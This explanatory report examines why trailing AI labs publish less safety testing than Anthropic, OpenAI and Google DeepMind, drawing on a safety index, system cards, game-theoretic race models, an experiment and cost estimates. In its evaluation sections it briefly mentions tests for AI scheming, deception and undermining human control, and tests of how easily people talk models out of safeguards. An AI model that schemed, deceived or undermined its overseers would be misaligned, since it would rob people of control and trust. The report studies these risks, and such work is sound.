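# Why trailing AI labs do less safety work, apart from race incentives

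## The safety gap between leading and trailing AI labs

As of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the development of general-purpose AI models. Trailing companies, including Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in China, release models that match what the leaders offered some months earlier. They also do less safety work that outsiders can see. The leaders test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and publish long accounts of the results. Most of the trailing companies publish little about such testing, and several publish nothing. The safety gap is this difference in testing for danger and publishing about it.

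The familiar explanation is that companies that are behind skimp on safety to catch up. Other explanations fit many of the same facts, and it matters which is right because a company that lacks the staff to run safety tests needs a different remedy from one whose founder thinks the danger is imaginary.

### How far behind the trailing labs are

A trailing lab is a developer of general-purpose AI whose best model is months behind the best public models. Analysts measure the lag by taking the trailing model's score on a set of tests, finding the earliest leading model that reached the same score, and counting the months between the two releases.

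Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a paid API. This comparison fits the divide between leading and trailing labs fairly well, since DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release weights while the three leading labs keep their best models' weights private. However, it leaves out any trailing lab that also keeps its weights private.

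Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of ability. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer on hacking. In a 16 October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the strongest open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

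Estimates of the gap vary with the test and the date. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the same method to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its estimate for mid-2026 was 3.4 months, when the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was level with GPT-5.4. Over the years covered, the lag has ranged from 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024, to 2.2 months, for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a larger lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Public questions tend to end up in training data, so the private tests may well be more accurate. A trailing lab in late 2026 is therefore roughly four months behind on general ability and half a year behind on hacking, and possibly further behind on tests that its engineers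 have never seen.

### Evaluations, system cards and safety frameworks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these evaluations usually cover automated hacking, AI research that a model carries out by itself, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it.

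A system card, which some labs call a model card, is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards.

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy requires more protection. These policies also set conditions for halting development or release if the developer's safeguards fall short, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In principle, the lab sets a threshold in its framework, evaluations measure whether a model has reached it, and the lab publishes the result in a system card.

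### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The fullest comparison of labs' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability), governance, and information sharing. Most of the evidence is public, including system cards, research papers, policies, test results, and press reports. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey.

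Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies. Six are academics in machine learning or AI governance, and the seventh founded a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. They gave letter grades for each domain against absolute standards rather than relative to other companies. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domains for an overall score.

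| Lab | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Governance | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | B | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B- | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | B- | C- | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D | F | D- | C- | F |
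| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D | D- | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F | F | F | F |

The three leading labs average 2.32 and the other six average 0.75. The largest gap between consecutive labs in the ranking is between Google DeepMind in third place and Meta in fourth. The order within the lower group has changed since the previous edition, when xAI ranked above Meta. No lab scored well in absolute terms. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold.

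With the letter grades converted back into numbers, the gap is widest in risk assessment, where the leading labs score 1.97 points higher than the other six, followed by information sharing at 1.95 and governance at 1.90. It narrows to about 1.4 in current harms, the domain that relies most on benchmark tests of how models behave. Z.ai and Alibaba, with a C- each, are close behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind in that domain. The gap is smallest in existential safety, because the leading labs themselves barely passed.

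To grade risk assessment, the reviewers considered whether a lab runs dangerous-capability evaluations and how fully it explains its methods for eliciting a model's capabilities. They also looked for controlled trials of how much a model helps people do harm, outside review of the lab's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. The institute's staff chose one flagship model from each lab and recorded what its documents contained about evaluations for five dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, scheming (a model pursuing its own aims while hiding them), and the manipulation of people.

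Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 has material on all five areas. On weapons alone, it describes long practical tasks in virology, a test of whether the model could get past the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and sessions in which nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives results on 350 virology questions that the test's makers had kept private and on 15 simulated networks that the model tried to break into. It also reports tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached its framework's High threshold in both biology and hacking, but not the Critical threshold. It published nothing on manipulation.

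Meta's report on its model Muse Spark shows that a lab outside the leading three can go through the whole procedure. Meta judged that the model, without safeguards, met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It added safeguards, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", and released the model. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 is much thinner. It compares the model's scores on a handful of tests with those of other models, but it has no data on automated AI research and does not give the model's risk level.

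The remaining reports contain almost nothing on these dangers. The institute marked DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 "Not Mentioned" for all five. Z.ai's report on GLM-5 contains one relevant number, a score of 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a public test of finding vulnerabilities in real software. Z.ai presented the score as a measure of skill, and the institute's staff did not count it as risk assessment.

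The leading labs' C+ grades reflect gaps in their own safety testing. No lab ran a controlled trial with human participants on the flagship model under review, and almost none had its evaluations checked by truly independent reviewers. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after its own staff had used the model widely for some time. The leading labs' testing is therefore incomplete, while the trailing labs, as far as outsiders can tell, do almost none.

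### Tests of the models themselves

Outsiders can also test a model without the developer's cooperation. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, does this through an online platform that tracks the risks of leading models. It launched the second version on 19 July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The platform plots 47 models from American and Chinese developers by capability and safety scores, which cover hacking, biological and chemical risk, manipulation, and loss of control over the model.

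American models have stronger safeguards than Chinese models on average. Nathan Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in July, argues in *Nathan Goes to China*, on his podcast Cognitive Revolution, that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the difference. He sees the same pattern in the work of Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research group that studies how easily people can talk models out of their safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to break, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were easier, and the Chinese models were easier still, so a smaller national gap remains even without the two leaders. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, proposed in 2024 that safety and capability should rise at the same rate, along a "45-degree line". Labenz reports that Chinese researchers do not much dispute that safety lags capability in their country's models, so the gap is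 not an artefact of Western measurement.

This evidence calls for caution because Labenz gives no figure for the effect of removing the two companies and because Anthropic sponsors his podcast. A safety score also doesn't measure the safety gap in the strict sense. A model may reliably refuse dangerous requests even if its maker never ran a dangerous-capability evaluation, and a lab may test thoroughly but still release a model that people can trick.

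The comparison is still useful because it groups the labs differently. Google DeepMind belongs with Anthropic and OpenAI on the institute's index, but its Gemini model is grouped with Grok on resistance to trickery. If distance from the front explained everything, a leading lab should have strong safeguards as well as long system cards, and Google DeepMind is at least a partial exception. Nationality doesn't separate the labs neatly either, since the three companies that failed the index outright are American, Chinese and French.

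### What public evidence can and cannot settle

From outside, a lab that does not test for danger looks the same as one that tests and keeps the results to itself. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its reviewers often could not tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. Its survey of the companies was meant to help, but it mostly added information about labs that were already open. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

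The same doubt applies to the most striking figure on Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those had results out by launch. For 813 models it found no safety disclosure at all. China Economic Review's summary of the findings, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), points out that the companies could have tested in private. A total of 857 models from nine companies must also include many minor releases, so the percentage is a weaker guide to flagship models than it seems.

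One "Not Mentioned" entry in the index is now out of date. On 26 November 2026 Concordia AI released *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation of a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek commissioned it and agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. If the 0813 in the model's name is a date, the evaluation came out more than three months after the model, which is later than a system card would normally appear.

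The index's scores also call for caution because many of its indicators reward public self-governance: publishing a safety framework, a whistleblowing policy, or instructions to the model, signing voluntary pledges, and answering the institute's own survey. The labs that lead the ranking tend to do these things, while a company that deals privately with its regulator gets little credit for it. The institute knows of this problem and gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules, which require companies to register their services and undergo security assessments before launch. The institute also has a stake in the subject, since it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

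This bias probably exaggerates the gap but doesn't create it. xAI is an American company that has published a framework and signed up to the same voluntary norms as the leaders, and it still scored 0.65. Mistral, which works under the European Union's AI law, came last. The institute's summary of Chinese rules lists no binding national requirement to assess the most severe risks, so undisclosed compliance with those rules cannot explain the blanks in the risk-assessment sheets.

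### Race pressure and five other explanations

The race explanation is that trailing labs spend their money and time on capability and release early because they value catching up more than the safety they give up. Another possible reason is that trailing labs are smaller and have too few safety staff and too little money to run the tests and write them up. Their managers may also consider the tests pointless because they believe a model weaker than those already on the market cannot add much danger. For labs that release open weights, the business model may be the cause, since the developer cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model or take it back, and many of the usual safeguards stop working. Founders and chief executives also disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and those who doubt it have little reason to pay for tests of catastrophic risk. Finally, governments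 have different requirements, and a lab may publish little about severe risks because its home country's rules and customs leave such matters to the state.

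## What race models predict for a lab that is behind

A race model is a formal model in which rivals trade safety for speed because being first is worth more. Race models leave out almost everything else about a lab, including staff numbers, business models, founders' opinions and national rules, so any difference in safety between two teams comes from the competition between them. This makes them a stricter version of the race explanation than the usual one. Some models predict that the weakest team cuts the most corners, while others predict that a team cuts fewer corners the further it falls behind.

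### Racing to the Precipice

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so each unit of safety a team adds reduces its progress by one unit. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

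A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another.

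Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the strongest team leads the runner-up by d. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can win only by choosing safety below s − d, and winning that way is worth about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up holds back as long as s − d is no greater than s(1 − e), which rearranges to s ≤ d/e. The leader chooses the highest safety at which it still wins, which is d/e, or complete safety if d is larger than e.

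For example, suppose e is 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. The runner-up could win by dropping its own safety to 0.2, but that win would be worth only 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same (0.4 × 0.5), so the runner-up has no reason to try. With a lead of 0.05, the leader's safety is only 0.1, and its AI has a 90% chance of ending in disaster. The leader's own ability is the same in both cases, and its safety is lower only because its rival is closer behind.

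Armstrong and colleagues give no formula for the runner-up's safety, but one follows from the same reasoning. If the runner-up were any more careful than s − d, the leader could also be more careful and still win, so in equilibrium the runner-up's safety is exactly d below the leader's. In the example, it is 0.2 when the gap is 0.2 and 0.05 when the gap is 0.05. The trailing team is less safe than the leader, as the race explanation requires, but it becomes safer as it falls further behind.

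The result changes when each team knows its own capability and can only guess at the others'. Suppose capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount. The team gains if the cut lifts it past a rival that would otherwise have won. Winning is worth s, and losing to a nearly identical rival is worth s(1 − e), so the gain is s × e. The cut hurts the team if it would have won anyway, because its AI is now slightly more likely to fail. A team of capability c beats all n − 1 rivals with probability cⁿ⁻¹. The chance that a small cut changes who wins is proportional to (n − 1)cⁿ⁻²/(1 − k), where k is the amount by which safety rises with each unit of capability. Dividing by 1 − k accounts for rivals' scores being closer together than their capabilities.

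Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s × e(n − 1) = c(1 − k). If safety is proportional to capability, so that s = kc, the equation holds when k = 1/(e(n − 1) + 1). Each team's safety is therefore c/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For three teams with e = 0.5 the divisor is 2:

| Capability | Chance of having the highest capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 0.30 |
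| 0.3 | 9% | 0.15 |

The weak team cuts safety most because it risks least by doing so. A riskier AI only hurts a team that wins, and a team of capability 0.3 would win 9 per cent of the time. This argument is the clearest formal version of the claim that trailing labs skimp on safety.

In both versions of the model, the most capable team always wins and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the weak teams' carelessness never causes one. The danger comes from leaders who cut safety to stay ahead. For three teams with e = 0.5, the paper's formulas give a 33 per cent chance of disaster if no team knows even its own capability, 53 per cent if all capabilities are public, and 62.5 per cent if each team knows only its own.

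Real labs are somewhere between the public and private cases. Anyone can measure the gap between released models, but nobody outside a lab knows what it has in training. The formula that applies to a trailing lab therefore depends on how much it trusts the public scores.

### Luck, distance and giving up

In the 2013 model, a team with a tiny advantage is certain to win. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called this assumption extreme, since progress in AI depends on many decisions with uncertain results. They built a two-player version in which they could vary decisiveness, or how likely a small advantage is to bring victory. They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm, so the loser's safety affects the overall risk too.

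Luck makes a race more dangerous by giving weaker players, who take more risks, a better chance of winning. It also reduces the incentive to cut corners, because doing so improves a player's chances less. When capabilities are public, this second effect is stronger except between players who are close together, and players who find that they are far apart compete less. When capabilities are private, weak players can't tell how far behind they are and keep taking risks. The race also becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety counts, partly because losers tend to be the weaker players, who cut more corners than leaders, and partly because each player leaves some of the safety work to the other.

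Distance has a similar effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models races between states. Each state learns about a risky technology over time, and in each period it chooses whether to deploy now or wait until it understands the technology better. A deployed version can be more capable and riskier, or weaker and safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very far behind, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard is closer, it gambles on the risky technology, and the shared risk falls if it draws level.

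Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and runners who are neck and neck have a fair chance without cheating. A runner a little way back can win only by cutting a corner. By this analogy, safety is lowest when the gap is moderate. In earlier models of patent races, which they cite, a large gap can also discourage a laggard altogether.

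*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews laboratory experiments on contests, in which people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. The size of the effect depended on the rules, the participants' gender and whether they had won or lost before. As in the table above, someone who will probably lose anyway gives up little when a gamble fails.

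None of these models gives, in months, how far behind a lab can fall before it stops racing, but a calibration by the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a rough idea. In Gan's model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and each lab's chance of winning depends on when it reaches a very advanced AI. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, against a third if all three are level. By the same formula, a lab four months behind two level rivals still wins about 27 per cent of the time, and a lab a year behind about 17 per cent. Gan chose the formula's sensitivity to time so that the labs in the model race at an assumed speed, rather than estimating it from data. But if it is roughly right, most of the trailing labs are close enough to keep racing.

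### When unsafe work is faster

Another family of models leaves out capability and has teams choose between safe and unsafe work. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), two teams work through a number of development steps towards a large prize. Safe work costs extra. Unsafe work is faster but risks a setback that wipes out the team's gains. A team also loses its income for a step if it is caught ignoring precautions.

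Suppose unsafe work is v times as fast as safe work, and a team that never takes precautions has a probability p of a setback. Two unsafe teams finish v times sooner than two safe ones and share the same prize, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. If the prize is large and close, both teams are therefore better off being safe when v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p > 1 − 1/v.

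The condition for teams to choose safety is stricter. Against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe team gets half the prize if the rival is safe and nothing if it is unsafe. An unsafe team gets the whole prize if the rival is safe and half if it is unsafe. In both cases the unsafe team gets its share v times sooner, but only with probability 1 − p. A team therefore does better by being safe only when p > 1 − 1/(3v).

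If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, both teams drift towards unsafe work even though both would prefer that everyone worked safely. The time lost to precautions pushes them into it. The cost of precautions is tiny beside the prize, so it appears in neither threshold.

When a race is many thousands of steps long, income from each step matters more than finishing first, and safe teams can take over even at moderate risk. A lab whose managers expect transformative AI within a few years should therefore cut safety work more than one whose managers expect it in several decades, regardless of their positions in the race.

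Neither team in this model starts ahead, so it makes no direct prediction about labs that are behind. It does describe how cuts to safety work spread. One strategy that Han and colleagues tested starts safe and then copies the rival's last move, on the reasoning that a safe team will abandon its precautions rather than fall behind. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same game on networks where a few players have many rivals and most have only a few. Unsafe work became rarer on these networks under almost all conditions. An industry in which everybody watches three leading companies may be closer to that kind of network than to a group of equal competitors.

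### Models from 2026

Three models from 2026 deal with the AI industry more directly. In the first, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

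Once the number of firms passes a certain point, they race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. According to the same article, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and carefully, its competitors should slow down too.

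Extra resources always bring advanced AI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because a firm has room to spend on safety as well as speed, but they make it more dangerous when there are more. A trailing lab's lack of money can therefore be part of the race explanation, and a grant would not necessarily lead the lab to run more safety tests.

In Gan's model, which makes different assumptions, labs also race faster when there are more of them. Each lab chooses the share of its computing power to spend on capability research, and that share rises from 11 per cent with two labs to 50 per cent with three and to the maximum of 95 per cent with four. Every lab's safety share is fixed at 5 per cent, so the model cannot explain why one lab tests less than another. It does suggest that extra safety work can make labs race faster. When Gan raised every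 lab's safety share to 25 per cent, the labs sped up. The chance of catastrophe still fell from 75 per cent to 54 per cent, but a common limit on speed would reduce it to 6 per cent at the original safety share.

A firm's position in the race matters most in the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The paper responds to a September 2026 call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development so that safety research can catch up. In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

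Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, the firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may pause to let safety and its rival get closer. Once level, the firms advance together, only as fast as safety does. The follower races in both patterns. In the pacing pattern, it does so because a leader is less willing to wait for a slow follower.

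Whether racing or pacing is stable depends on the rate of disaster from racing. Let a firm's profits grow at rate a with its own progress and shrink at rate b with its rival's, and let safety advance at a fraction g of full speed. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(a − b), only racing is stable, and if it is above (1 − g)a, only pacing is. In between, either can be. In the paper's example, a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the disaster rate is 0.9. There a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races at once. That small difference is enough to make the leader race. If the rival would also slow down once it caught up, the leader would do better to pace.

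This race model assumes that firms do not choose how much to test and that risk depends only on the more capable firm, so a follower adds no danger by hurrying until it overtakes the leader. The second assumption resembles the view that a weaker AI system cannot add much risk. Firms are more tempted to break a slowdown if they can keep internal models secret for a while before release, because they can build a larger lead before their rivals find out.

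### An experiment with 338 people

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment on how people behave in this kind of race. Han also led the work on the two-speed race model, and the experiment uses a version of it. They recruited people through an online platform and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company in a technology race against one other participant.

In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step, and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more within each round. If both played Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both played Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each time. When it ended, the player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, which was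 far more than a player could earn in any one round.

Playing Unsafe carried a private risk only for the winner, who could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. As in the 2013 model, a player who expected to lose therefore expected no penalty for playing Unsafe.

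The researchers registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the data supported none of them. They expected people to play more safely with a 90 per cent maximum risk than with 60 per cent, but participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups. They also expected a participant's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, more than the other two groups.

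The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, comes from later exploratory analysis. In the fullest regression, each step a participant was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This estimate applies only to rounds that followed one in which both players chose Safe. It is barely significant (p = 0.048), and the p-value is 0.113 if the participant's first choice of the game is left out of the predictors. In the preregistered regression, the effect is about the same size and the p-value is 0.064.

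The direction of the effect also varies. If a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had just chosen Safe, the coefficients imply the opposite result, that players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler regression, which assumes position always has the same effect, also weakly supports this opposite result. The paper's title overstates the evidence.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the main regressions, the odds that a participant played Unsafe roughly doubled after a rival had done so. In the registered regression, which allows each pair of players its own general level of unsafe play, this association is less than half as large and has a p-value of 0.057. People may copy unsafe rivals, or some of the pattern may come from pairs that were more reckless from the start. The paper warns against treating any of these associations as causal.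 Its participants were also members of the public playing for a few pounds, with no company or shareholders to answer to.

Winners played Unsafe more often than losers. This follows from the rules, so it isn't evidence against the claim that trailing labs do less safety work. Both players go through the same number of rounds, and each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so the player who has chosen Unsafe more often is always ahead.

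A snapshot of leaders and laggards is hard to interpret, in this experiment and outside it, because falling behind may make a player reckless, while recklessness moves a player to the front. The snapshot mixes these two effects, which can cancel out, and this may be why the position effect changes sign from one regression to the next.

The current pattern among AI labs differs from the experiment's. The three leading labs have the best safety scores in the Future of Life Institute's index. If they had taken the lead by skipping safety work, they should score worse than their rivals. Either skipping it speeds up progress only a little, or the leaders have some other advantage, such as money, that supports both progress and testing. Such an advantage would produce a safety gap even if competition did not affect any lab's choices.

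### Four predictions

The race explanation makes four predictions about the safety gap, with uneven support. One is that a lab does less safety work the further behind it is. In the 2013 model, this holds when capabilities are private, but when they are public, the runner-up becomes more careful as it falls further behind. A lab too far behind to win may also stop racing, so the race explanation predicts the least safety work at labs within reach of the front. Racing is a poor explanation for a lab that has clearly given up on reaching the front and still does no safety testing.

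Race models also predict that any lab, including the leader, will cut safety when its lead shrinks or its rivals make cuts. This prediction has better support, both from the formula for the leader's safety and from the participants who played unsafely after a rival did. The leading labs may have been responding to such pressure when they weakened their pledges to pause development. The prediction also implies that a leader's good safety record doesn't guarantee how it will behave when a competitor is a few weeks behind.

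In the 2013 model and in Han's, a team gives up safety to gain time, so both models predict that a trailing lab will cut the safety work that delays a release. Weeks of expert testing before launch cause delay, as does waiting for outside evaluators to finish. Publishing a safety framework, or writing up results that a lab already has, takes very little time. A lab that is merely in a hurry should therefore test less and later, but still publish these documents. Hurry alone doesn't explain why they are also missing at several trailing labs.

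Finally, race models predict that a lab will test less after it falls behind and more after it pulls ahead, even if its owner, staff, business model and government stay the same. Checking this requires comparing a lab with its own past as well as with its rivals. These other factors are hard to hold constant because the race can change them too. A lab under pressure to catch up may hire engineers instead of safety researchers, in which case its small safety staff is partly a result of the race.

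## Smaller safety staffs and budgets

A small lab could do less safety work than a large one even if it had no rival to catch, because much of the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on the lab's size. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a lab with 200 employees, like one with 3,000, needs people who understand virology, software that lets the model work through long practical tasks, and a defensible view of what result should count as dangerous.

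A fixed amount of safety work takes up a larger share of a smaller company's staff. Suppose, for illustration, that a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations and the system card reporting them takes 15 specialists a year. That is 0.5 per cent of a staff of 3,000 but 7.5 per cent of a staff of 200. If both companies put 3 per cent of their people on safety, the larger has 90 and can spare 15 for this job, while the smaller has only six. The two companies would publish very different amounts of safety work even if their managers worried equally about catastrophe and felt equally hurried.

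### What testing costs

System cards describe tests without giving their cost, but the descriptions show how much labour the tests take. To measure how well GPT-5.5 could do AI research, OpenAI's staff collected 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments and 20 problems that had each held up senior staff for at least a day. Google DeepMind measured how well its Gemini models could manipulate people in a study with human participants, which an ethics committee reviewed. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that eight outside organisations had helped test Muse Spark. One looked for deception, another tested hacking, and four, including the consultancy Deloitte, helped with biological risks.

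The people who can do this work are expensive. In February 2026 OpenAI filled a safety post advertised at $555,000 a year with a hire from Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026). At that salary the 15 specialists in the example would cost $8.3 million a year, though most would presumably earn less.

Computing is cheaper, at least for standard tests. Running nine models through nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, cost about $40,000, or about $4,400 per model, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). But costs vary with the set-up. One run of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829 with a frontier model. In another comparison, costs on identical tasks differed 33-fold, mostly because of the software that testers had built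 around the model.

Thorough testing costs much more than standard testing. In hacking tests with the security company Irregular, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models released since November 2025 can make good use of text budgets 10 to 50 times larger than before. A text budget limits how much a model may read and write before the test stops. Raising it that much would increase the cost of a $3,000 test to between $30,000 and $150,000. UK AISI later found that fixed budgets can understate what models can do in software engineering, mathematics and healthcare tasks. A lab that tests cheaply is therefore likely to overestimate its model's safety.

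A trailing lab's computing bill for evaluations should be lower than a leader's. Ben Cottier estimates in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that thorough and timely evaluation at the frontier might cost millions of dollars a year. But he adds that a given level of ability becomes much cheaper to run soon after a model first reaches it. A lab four months behind is mostly testing for abilities that the leaders have already found.

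A trailing lab can also use tests that others have developed. In 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of the work of CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, at up to $84 million. That included $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. One lab needs far less than an agency that covers the whole industry, but if developing tests also costs a lab more than running them, using other people's tests avoids the larger expense. Meta has used Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind has used RE-Bench, a public set of AI research tasks. Labs can also share expensive trials. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped to pay for a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons.

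Outside testing need not cost a lab much in fees either. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no financial ties to CAISI, UK AISI or METR, although it gives outside testers free use of its models. Google DeepMind pays its testers. Delay may be a bigger burden than fees. Two labs each reported that the longest uninterrupted access any outside tester had before release was between two and three weeks.

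These figures suggest that a serious testing programme costs between several million and a few tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly for staff. Some trailing labs can easily afford that, but it would strain the budgets of others.

### Counting safety staff

The most widely quoted head count comes from Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Olson called her numbers a rough estimate. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

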